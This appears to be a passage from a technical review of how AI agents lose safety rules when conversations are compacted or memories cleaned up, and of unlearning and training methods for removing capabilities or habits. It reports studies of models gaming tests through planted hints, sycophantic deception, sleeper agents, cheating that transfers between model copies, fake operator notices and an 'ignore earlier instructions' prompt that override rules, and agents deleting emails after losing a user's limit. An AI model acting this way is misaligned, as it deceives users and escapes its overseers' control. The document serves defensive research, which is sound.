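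The 63% survival rate of "don't touch" limits is probably a better guide for safety rules than 81%. That 63% covers only one compaction. If each later compaction kept the same share, about a quarter of the limits would remain after three.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the effect of repeated rounds of summarising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five, although the prompt told it to keep every safety rule word for word. The researchers cut overlong summaries to the target length before counting, so a rule near the end could count as lost even if the model had kept it. But the automatic count also accepted loose wording. People who checked a sample from several methods found that 28% of the rules scored as preserved were weaker than the originals. Most of these came after the heaviest compression, where a rule could keep its key words but lose a qualifier,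 such as "without approval" in "Never delete customer records without approval".

### Scheduled clean-up of stored memories

Memory stores fill up as well, and software can tidy them between tasks. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature called dreaming that does this. It reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories on a schedule, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Developers can let changes take effect automatically or review them first.

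Replacing contradicted entries is sensible for facts such as a server's address, but it could be dangerous for rules. Suppose a developer at the shop tells the assistant that it needn't ask before touching customer data today, because the team is working on a test copy. A clean-up that keeps the newest entry could replace the standing rule with this one-day exception. Keeping the original store makes the mistake reversible if somebody notices it.

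*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how memory-writing software removes the limits on a memory's use. For example, a third party reports that a user lives in Seattle, and the software stores "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had confirmed it. The agent may then change the user's profile based on that memory. Even if the claim is true, its source had no authority to request the change.

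The researchers built 350 pairs of histories with the same claim and the same later task. In one history the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the action. They tried seven sets of memory-writing instructions with each of seven models. The limits disappeared at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the software left out 74% of these claims, kept 8% with their limits and 18% without them, so it lost the limits on about two thirds of the claims it kept.

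When agents were given such stripped memories directly, they took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. They took the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it, and could hardly have told the two situations apart because the stored text was the same. Describing the source in the memory's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced them to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when combined with the description. In a full test, where a model assigned the labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many authorised tasks as before.

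A label that records only a note's source would not have stopped the shop's faulty note, because that note came from an authorised developer. The label would also need to record how long the permission lasts and which task it covers.

### Pinning rules outside the summary

The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the text that the model summarises. In what Chen calls constraint pinning, the software stores each rule separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, though a true rate of about 1.6% could still produce no violations in 189 runs. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation.

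Rules in the system prompt also survived in Chen's tests, because the software didn't summarise that prompt. The system prompt is the simplest place for rules that the team knows in advance. An instruction like Yue's arrives in an ordinary message, so something has to recognise it as a rule before it can be protected.

Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any rules to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules, and agents chose the compliant answer in 93–96% of multiple-choice tests. Telling the ordinary summarising model to look for rules worked less well and preserved fewer than 40% of them in long chats. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted every line of an agent's instructions by type, kept safety rules and procedures unchanged, and compressed the rest. Their method preserved 96% of safety rules over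 five rounds.

Both methods fail if the software doesn't recognise a rule. In one test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini identified every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking the model whether removing the line would make some action unsafe raised this to 90%. At the shop, the statement that the customer table has no backup should restrict what the assistant does, even though it doesn't contain "must" or "never".

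The pinned text can also outgrow the available space. In the few sets of instructions that were crowded with rules and procedures, Zerhoudi and colleagues' system reported in 28% of cases that it couldn't compact them safely. Without its final check, it would have silently dropped more than half of the rules on average. Stopping with a warning is safer, but somebody then has to shorten the rules or split the task.

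Restating a lost rule may not be enough to make the agent follow it. When Wang and colleagues restated the user's instruction after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had already recast the job as deleting emails, and a reminder doesn't correct that description.

Pinned rules also need a way to expire. In Wang and colleagues' method, the list of pinned rules only grows, so it could keep forbidding deletion after the user has allowed it. But if any message can cancel a rule, a false one can too. In Chen's tests, a fake operator notice raised violations from 0% to 17% despite pinning. Marking the rule as impossible to cancel in conversation only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel. At the shop, this could be a settings page that the assistant can read but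 not edit.

### Enforcing rules in code and checking each summary

A rule enforced in code still works if a summary leaves it out. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done no damage. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares written security rules with the controls built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of these controls, a deny rule, blocks any command, file path or web address that matches a pattern.

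Many rules are harder to convert. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite this comparison in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* as finding no matching control for 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files. A control counted as a match only if it covered the rule's conditions without extra code and without blocking much else. For example, a deny rule can stop all deletions from the customer table, but the shop wants to allow deletions that a developer has approved, so it would need its own program to check for approval.

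That program can't rely on the conversation for evidence, because a summary might turn "the developer approved 12 deletions" into "the developer approved deletions". Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals outside the prompt and counting how often the agent uses each one. Otherwise, an agent that retries or resumes a task might use a single approval several times.

Checking each summary can protect rules that code can't enforce. In the design by Shah and Kathrotia, the software saves the user's rules before compaction, and a model then compares each one with the new summary. If a rule is missing, a fixed program blocks the summary or repairs it. The model only reports the results of the comparison and can't let a faulty summary through on other grounds.

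Shah and Kathrotia tested their checks on 120 simulated runs with planted faults, 20 of which involved compaction. Simple checks that use no language model caught 91.7% of all faults. The ten they missed were all rules lost through paraphrasing, so they missed half of the compaction faults. Adding the language model's comparison raised the total to 98.3%. They note that nobody has measured how well such a comparison works on real failures.

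A team can also avoid some summaries by having the software replace old tool output, such as file listings and test logs, with placeholders while leaving the user's messages intact. Such output makes up much of a long session. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents using placeholders solved as many programming problems as agents using summaries, at lower cost. In a very long session, placeholders only delay summarising, because the messages themselves eventually fill the context. Saving the full conversation to a file is a weaker safeguard, because an agent that no longer knows a rule existed has little reason to search for it.

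### Who approves a clean-up

Compaction happens in the middle of a task, often many times. At the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tested, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run, and few people would stay to approve every summary. With a scheduled memory clean-up, the agent can keep using the old store while a person reviews the changes.

The reviewer has to see what the clean-up removed as well as the new text, because a memory file that is missing a rule looks the same as one that never needed it. At the shop, the software could show each merged entry next to its sources and separately list every restriction that the clean-up deleted, shortened or made conditional. A developer would then see "ask before touching customer data" beside the one-day exception that was about to replace it.

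If the clean-up changes 60 entries a week and 57 are duplicate addresses and old file names, a developer who has to review them all may soon approve the whole batch by habit. The shop could apply routine changes automatically and require approval only for changes to restrictions or permissions and for anything the software can't classify. This brings back the risk that the software misses a rule phrased as a fact, so the developer should also read a random sample of the automatic changes.

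The team also needs to decide what happens when nobody reviews the list. If unreviewed changes take effect after a week, a safety rule could disappear while a developer is on holiday. If changes wait for review instead, outdated restrictions will stay in force until someone returns, which may delay the assistant's work but won't let it delete customer records without asking.

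## Unlearning knowledge and behaviour in a trained model

Clearing the shop's stores doesn't change the assistant's model, which the supplier has retrained every month on sessions without the migration check. If the supplier has a copy of the model from before the first retraining and a list of those sessions, it can drop them and train again from that copy. This is the cleanest repair, but it doesn't help if the habit of skipping the check came from the model's original training on a vast body of text, which is usually too expensive to repeat.

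Unlearning is the alternative that takes less compute. Developers train the finished model a little further so that it stops showing some knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest.

### Three objectives

The team prepares a forget set, with examples of what the model should unlearn, and a retain set, on which its performance should not drop. Most methods then adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms, one that damages performance on the forget set and one that preserves it on the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three main families of methods, which differ in how they damage performance on the forget set.

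Gradient difference works on the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next words a low probability. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient difference lowers it on the retain set but raises it on the forget set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, so the formula has no natural stopping point, and a long training run can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common related method, makes smaller updates once the unwanted text has become much less likely than it was under the original model.

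Maximum entropy gives the model a target instead. On the forget set, it trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over every possible next token, so that its answers carry no information:

$$L = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The term $L_{\text{uniform}}$ measures how far the predictions are from an even spread.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. For each token $t$ of forget text, RMU pushes the activation $h(t)$ at a chosen layer towards a random vector $u$, scaled by $c$. For retain text, it holds the activation near its original value $h_0(t)$:

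$$L = \sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

The later layers then receive noise whenever the model reads about the unwanted subject.

### A toy model with two weights

Suppose two weights determine how likely a tiny model is to skip a step. The weight $g$ is its general tendency to skip steps, and $m$ applies only to migration checks. The model skips a migration check with probability $\sigma(g+m)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It can also legitimately skip a test that a developer has ruled out, which it does with probability $\sigma(g)$. At the start, $g = 2$ and $m = 1$.

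If the team only raises the loss on skipped migration checks, training lowers both weights by the same amount, because they contributed equally. By the time the model skips 5% of migration checks, $g$ is −1 and $m$ is −2, and the model has also mostly stopped skipping tests that developers have ruled out.

The team can put those tests in the retain set and add a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for any departure from the original 88%. As the bad habit approaches zero, the two pressures on $g$ balance when the model skips ruled-out tests with probability $0.88 - 1/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects the legitimate behaviour better but slows the forgetting, because it leaves only $m$ free to change.

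| Training | Skips migration checks | Skips ruled-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 88% |
| Forget set only, stopped at 5% | 5% | 27% |
| With a retain set, $\lambda = 2$ | Near 0% | 38% |
| With a retain set, $\lambda = 10$ | Near 0% | 78% |
| Forget set only, then ordinary training on ruled-out tests | 50% | 88% |

Legitimate behaviour that the team leaves out of the retain set gets no such protection. The last row shows that ordinary training can reverse the forgetting even when it includes no bad examples. The training brings $g$ back to 2 while $m$ stays at −2, so the model again skips half of all migration checks.

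### Suppression, removal and the speed of relearning

In the last row of the table, much of the forgetting was suppression. The model had stopped showing the habit, but its weights still held most of what it needed to resume it. If the habit had been removed, the model could relearn it no more easily than a model that never had it could learn it.

Lee and colleagues showed that outputs alone can't reveal whether a model has lost a capability or only stopped displaying it. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from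 random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

Relearning speed therefore measures what the weights still contain, but only when compared with the speed of a model that never had the knowledge. Any model can learn Korean eventually, so a result such as "recovered after 200 steps" means little without the number of steps a model that never knew Korean would need.

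Another design needs no second model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. The two groups overlapped as little as possible, so retraining on one should not have taught the other. On computer security questions, RMU cut accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After retraining, accuracy on questions about the facts left out of retraining was 54.6%, so the model had kept most of the knowledge.

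Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, like the weight $g$ in the toy model. Unlearning mostly moves the activations along these directions, and relearning moves them back. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that $T$ steps of relearning reverse along direction $k$ is about

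$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore aimed the unlearning at the minor directions. With the best combination, retraining raised accuracy on the security questions only from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 55.8% after retraining for the same base method without additions. Most of this reduction came from an existing technique, which alone lowered accuracy after retraining to 37.2%. Their own addition made little difference by itself.

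Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, summarise the wider evidence, mainly from studies up to 2025. Further training has consistently undone the effects of leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best defences last only several hundred steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one step can process many examples, but a gap would also be expected when developers test their own work. Methods that hold longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

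Newer work mostly reports that unlearning delays the recovery of removed knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods, each starting from 40% accuracy on hazardous questions. Under stronger attempts to restore the knowledge, accuracy generally recovered more slowly with the paper's own method than with the others, but it did recover, and the paper claims only increased resistance. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay as a score, which it tests on image classifiers.

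### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

The third model in the Korean experiment suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues first apply unlearning to a model, then train a new one from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary text (distillation). The new model learns only from those predictions, so it doesn't acquire the knowledge that remains in the old weights. In tests on languages and arithmetic, the new models relearned the removed material much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data from the start.

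However, distillation can't repair bad unlearning. In the arithmetic test, the team wanted to remove only multiplication and division. Before distillation, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the one unlearned with maximum entropy. Distilling the RMU model also helped less than distilling the maximum entropy model.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

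$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

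The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and the WMDP questions. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.9% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, on text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, so their only extra expense would be the unlearning step.

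*DUET* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a model prompted to withhold a subject. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, the prompted model's score on Harry Potter questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to an unrestricted model's 40. The student's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This test changed the prompt, not the weights, so it isn't evidence that the student would be slow to relearn the subject with further training.

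There is also reason to choose the new model's starting weights carefully. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a model to cheat at a computer chess game, had it write number sequences, and trained another copy of the same original model only on those sequences. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% without this training. In another test, a rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name partly transferred in the same way.

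Such transfer seems to depend on the two models sharing an origin. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not between different models. A student with random weights should therefore be safer than a second copy of the original. UNDO's student, which keeps part of the old weights, falls somewhere between the two. The chess model was openly cheating when it wrote the numbers, so that experiment doesn't show whether a habit suppressed by unlearning would also transfer.

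### Building a forget set for a habit

A team that wants to remove knowledge of dangerous chemistry from a model can collect texts about it, but can't do the same for deception, because the same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and a line of fiction in another. The team also can't remove the facts that the model misstates, because the model still needs them.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, built a forget set from the model's own behaviour. They mostly used trivia questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt that made agreeing with the user the assistant's goal. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly when asked plainly and endorsed the false belief when given the system prompt. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine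 Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the model's own output, pairing an ordinary prompt with a flattering answer the model gave to an altered prompt.

Tang and Khanna then compared several objectives on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They also checked whether the models could still keep a harmless secret, such as a surprise party, when asked to.

| Method | Deceptive answers, DeepSeek-R1 version | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30 (R1, QwQ) |
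|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28, 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25, 18 |
| Training on the model's plain answers | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2, 2 |
| PACT, their own method | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25, 28 |

NPO makes the false answer less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. On QwQ, many of the remaining answers dropped the false claim but still flattered the user.

Training the model to give its plain answer under pressure removed nearly all the deception. But the plain answers came from conversations without the system prompt, and the model learned to ignore system prompts in general, which Tang and Khanna call "context blindness". QwQ's compliance with an instruction to never use commas fell from 100% to 20%, while its scores on standard maths and knowledge tests hardly changed. For an agent, this side effect could be worse than the deception, since many of its safety rules are in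 the system prompt.

PACT avoids most of the damage by beginning its training answers with reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it, and by including harmless uses of system prompts in its retain set.

If the team can't list the unwanted behaviours, it can specify only what to keep. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maximise entropy on text it had generated, while also training it on medical questions. On one small Llama model, unlearning a list of harmful examples stopped all direct harmful requests but let through 21–23% of those disguised by jailbreak prompts. Exclusive unlearning let through at most 0.3% and kept medical accuracy close to its original level. The method removes every ability outside the chosen field, so it might suit a medical question-answering service but not the shop's assistant,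 whose job keeps changing.

### Whether the habit returns

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an influential early paper, found that deceptive behaviour trained into models persisted through safety training. Recent methods are better at stopping a behaviour that developers have already identified, but they differ in how long the improvement lasts.

In Tang and Khanna's experiment, the effect was brief. After ten training steps on deceptive answers to questions the model had not seen, an automatic count flagged 72% of QwQ's answers and 78% of the other model's as deceptive, even with PACT. Both figures are at or above the original rates. After the same ten steps, the untreated models deceived on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. This suggests that the treated models were returning to earlier behaviour, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because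 the untreated models had been hardest to sway on those questions.

The versions that Tang and Khanna tested stayed near their previous low rates of deception after 100 steps of ordinary training on honest answers to related questions. Tang and Khanna also tried simulating relearning during unlearning. This kept deception to 4% and 11% after ten deceptive examples, but the protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples, and the simulation made the context blindness worse.

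He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied a habit of gaming tests. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples, most of which contained a planted hint such as a line of grading code, until it followed hints to wrong answers. Hints turned a right answer into the planted wrong one on 26.1% of questions with the original model and 70.3% after the training. They then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 other hinted questions.

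| Method | Straight after removal | After 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Rewarding correct answers (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL, their own method | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL saves answers from the cheating model, makes the model continue from partway through one of them, and rewards it for recovering. The model thus practises abandoning a bad approach it has already started, which it would seldom do if every attempt began from a clean prompt. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the effect of simple training on correct answers lasted longer than PEARL's against 2,000 examples of cheating.

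Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the cheating examples, did badly in both models. It left GPT-OSS cheating on 44.7% of questions. On Qwen3-4B it reduced cheating to 0.6%, which would look like a success on its own, but the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly.

All three methods in the table left GPT-OSS harder to corrupt than the original model. The original reached 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of which showed cheating, while the treated models reached 22–36% after 2,000. Unless the original training ran for longer, the treatment gave the model new practice at resisting hints. Slow relearning can therefore reflect new resistance as well as the absence of old traces.

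He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. General safety examples reduced this to 3.8%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.8% with the safety examples and under 2% with PEARL. Both of these behaviours came from short, deliberate training, whereas Tang and Khanna worked on deception that released models already showed. Their case is closer to what a team would face, and the deception returned much faster.

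### Whether "unlearning" is the right word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of this work should have another name. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the twin standard as it applies to weights. After the removal of an exactly specified part $F$ of the training data $D$, the model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without $F$:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{unlearned model},\ \text{model retrained on } D \setminus F\big) \le \tau$$

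The team chooses the measure of distance and the tolerance $\tau$. Training a model to refuse, or scrambling its activations, would count as suppression or obfuscation.

They mainly argue that the loose term hides what a test has established. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning dataset without permission and then has to remove what the model learned from it. The model might refuse every question from that dataset and still use the skill it gained to solve new problems. It would then pass a test that only counts refusals but fail a comparison with a model retrained without the dataset.

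Yoon and colleagues also present the opposing case. Many operators only need a system not to reveal something, whatever its weights contain. Retraining a very large model for comparison may be impossible, and even a retrained model may still know the deleted fact from another source, or make up an answer because it has lost the evidence. Yoon and colleagues reply that difficulty doesn't change what a claim means, and that researchers who can't retrain should name the substitute they used. They accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if each label has matching evidence.

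Lee and colleagues use the broader meaning of unlearning, in which the forget set only illustrates an unwanted capability and need not come from the training data. This is often the more useful goal for safety, because a model that matches one retrained without the forget set can still be unsafe. But it is reasonable to demand a stated comparison under either meaning, and several results above would be hard to interpret without one.

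### Agents whose weights stay fixed in use

Many agents never change their weights while they work. They keep everything they learn on the job in notes, skills and other stores, where unlearning can't remove it. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that testing a model alone can't establish that a deployed agent has lost something.

Changing the weights still matters for behaviour the model learned in training, such as a tendency to game tests, because cleaning up the agent's stores would not change it. Removing knowledge from the weights helps less when the agent can look it up. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats answered questions about them once it had the relevant text in its context.

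Shallow suppression is also more useful when the weights are fixed, because no further training can restore the suppressed material. It is still not safe, since Yoon and colleagues note that paraphrases, other languages and jailbreak prompts often recover supposedly forgotten material without any training. An agent reads a lot of text that its team did not write, and that text could contain such prompts.

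The protection is weakest when the model is next retrained. At 20 deployments a week, a month of the shop's accepted sessions could contain more than 80 skipped checks, and in Tang and Khanna's tests ten examples were enough to restore a different habit. Even if the unlearning had worked perfectly the month before, the supplier would have to remove the sessions with skipped checks before every retraining and repeat the deployment probes afterwards.

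## Training a model so that a capability can be taken out later

Unlearning is hard because ordinary training spreads each thing a model learns across its weights and mixes it with everything else. Developers can avoid this by planning for removal before training starts. They can keep the unwanted material out of the training data, or make the model store what it learns from that material in a part of the network they can later delete.

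### Leaving the material out

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with texts related to biological threats and some without. Their filter first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain few or none of these terms and stay in without further checks. A small classifier then decides which of the others to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the search flags.

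The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, and the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. That is more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards in the comparison lasted. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid one of those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

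In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training data, because the hazardous-knowledge datasets they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without such documents. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning virology but not from learning to cut corners.

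### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A filter also depends on correct labels, because the model learns from every document the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduce this dependence with selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, in one test one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how much every weight changes. Here the label on the example decides which weights may change:

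| Label on the text | While the model predicts | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The whole network is active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Clearly harmless | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Uncertain | The whole network is active | All weights can change |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

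Mislabelled text does less damage with this method than with a filter because training on the labelled examples has already stored knowledge of the subject in the reserved weights. The model then relies heavily on those weights when it processes similar text, so training on an unlabelled article mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted subject and 144 million tokens of it were left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

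They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology. It took 350 steps to catch up with a model that had never lost the subject, compared with 50 after unlearning with RMU. Models trained on filtered data took 325 or 350 steps, so masking had almost no advantage over filtering on this measure. However, masking removed more biology than the strict filter while preserving more of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Training with masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

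In the toy model of skipped checks, suppose that examples of skipped migration checks are allowed to change only the weight $m$, while legitimate skips change the general weight $g$. Deleting $m$ then lowers the rate of skipped migration checks only from 95% to 88%, because the general tendency to skip checks also applies to migration checks.

### Modules that developers can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own module. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a few extra neurons for each subject to every layer. The output of a layer's neurons is

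$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the general part, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches a module off. During training, virology text always changes the virology module but changes the general weights only part of the time. The developers also switch on a random module now and then during general training, so that the model works with or without it.

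Switching off a module removes what that module learned, but the model keeps whatever it can infer from its general training. In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model at 65%.

The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones, and its four modules allow 16 combinations. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed about as much as filtering did, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. On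 the scale used for the story test, the model without its modules scored 60%, compared with 85% after filtering.

Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited attack. In July 2026 they wrote that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied it to production models. They don't yet know how best to train a modular model to follow instructions, or whether that training would weaken the separation.

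### Suppressing a subject throughout training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents from a training set, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on the most strongly medical quarter of the removed documents. Raising the loss can ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps limited the damage to other subjects.

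The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without filtering.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

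At the largest size, relearning took 20 times as long after suppression as after filtering alone. But an attacker could still undo the suppression with 2.09 million tokens, which is only 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

Filtering withstood only 0.1 million tokens here, compared with 85–92 million in the Wikipedia experiment and about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery. Part of the gap may arise because a model can improve its predictions of medical papers just by getting used to their style, while the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* required factual knowledge.

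### Missing information and fast relearning

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that keeping a model from learning something by filtering its training data doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it later.

Their counterexample is a model with a single adjustable number, $a$. The model multiplies its input, which is either −1 or +1, by $a$, and the correct answer is the input itself. Its developers never train it on this task and release it with $a = 0$, so it always answers zero, which gives no information about the correct answer. But the loss on every example is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$. The model can therefore learn the task in a single training step of size 1, which moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer correct.

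A second argument shows that two models with identical behaviour can relearn at different speeds. A language model's attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves these products, and so the model's answers, unchanged. But each step of plain gradient descent then has 64 times as much effect through the keys and one sixty-fourth as much through the queries.

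Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the published *Deep Ignorance* models and trained them for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology:

| Model | Rescaling factor | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on 100 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

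They conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of the scale of the weights. The last row supports part of this, because it shows that a developer could make an unfiltered model look resistant without removing anything.

The evidence that filtering itself adds nothing is weaker. On the questions left out of training, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6. With 100 questions and three runs, the remaining 6 points could be chance or a real effect of filtering. The researchers also didn't rescale the unfiltered model by 8, and doing so might have made it learn faster too.

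O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this question set, so they excluded questions that models could guess from the answers alone. Rosati and colleagues used the full set, so some of the accuracy their models gained may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

### What a defender can answer

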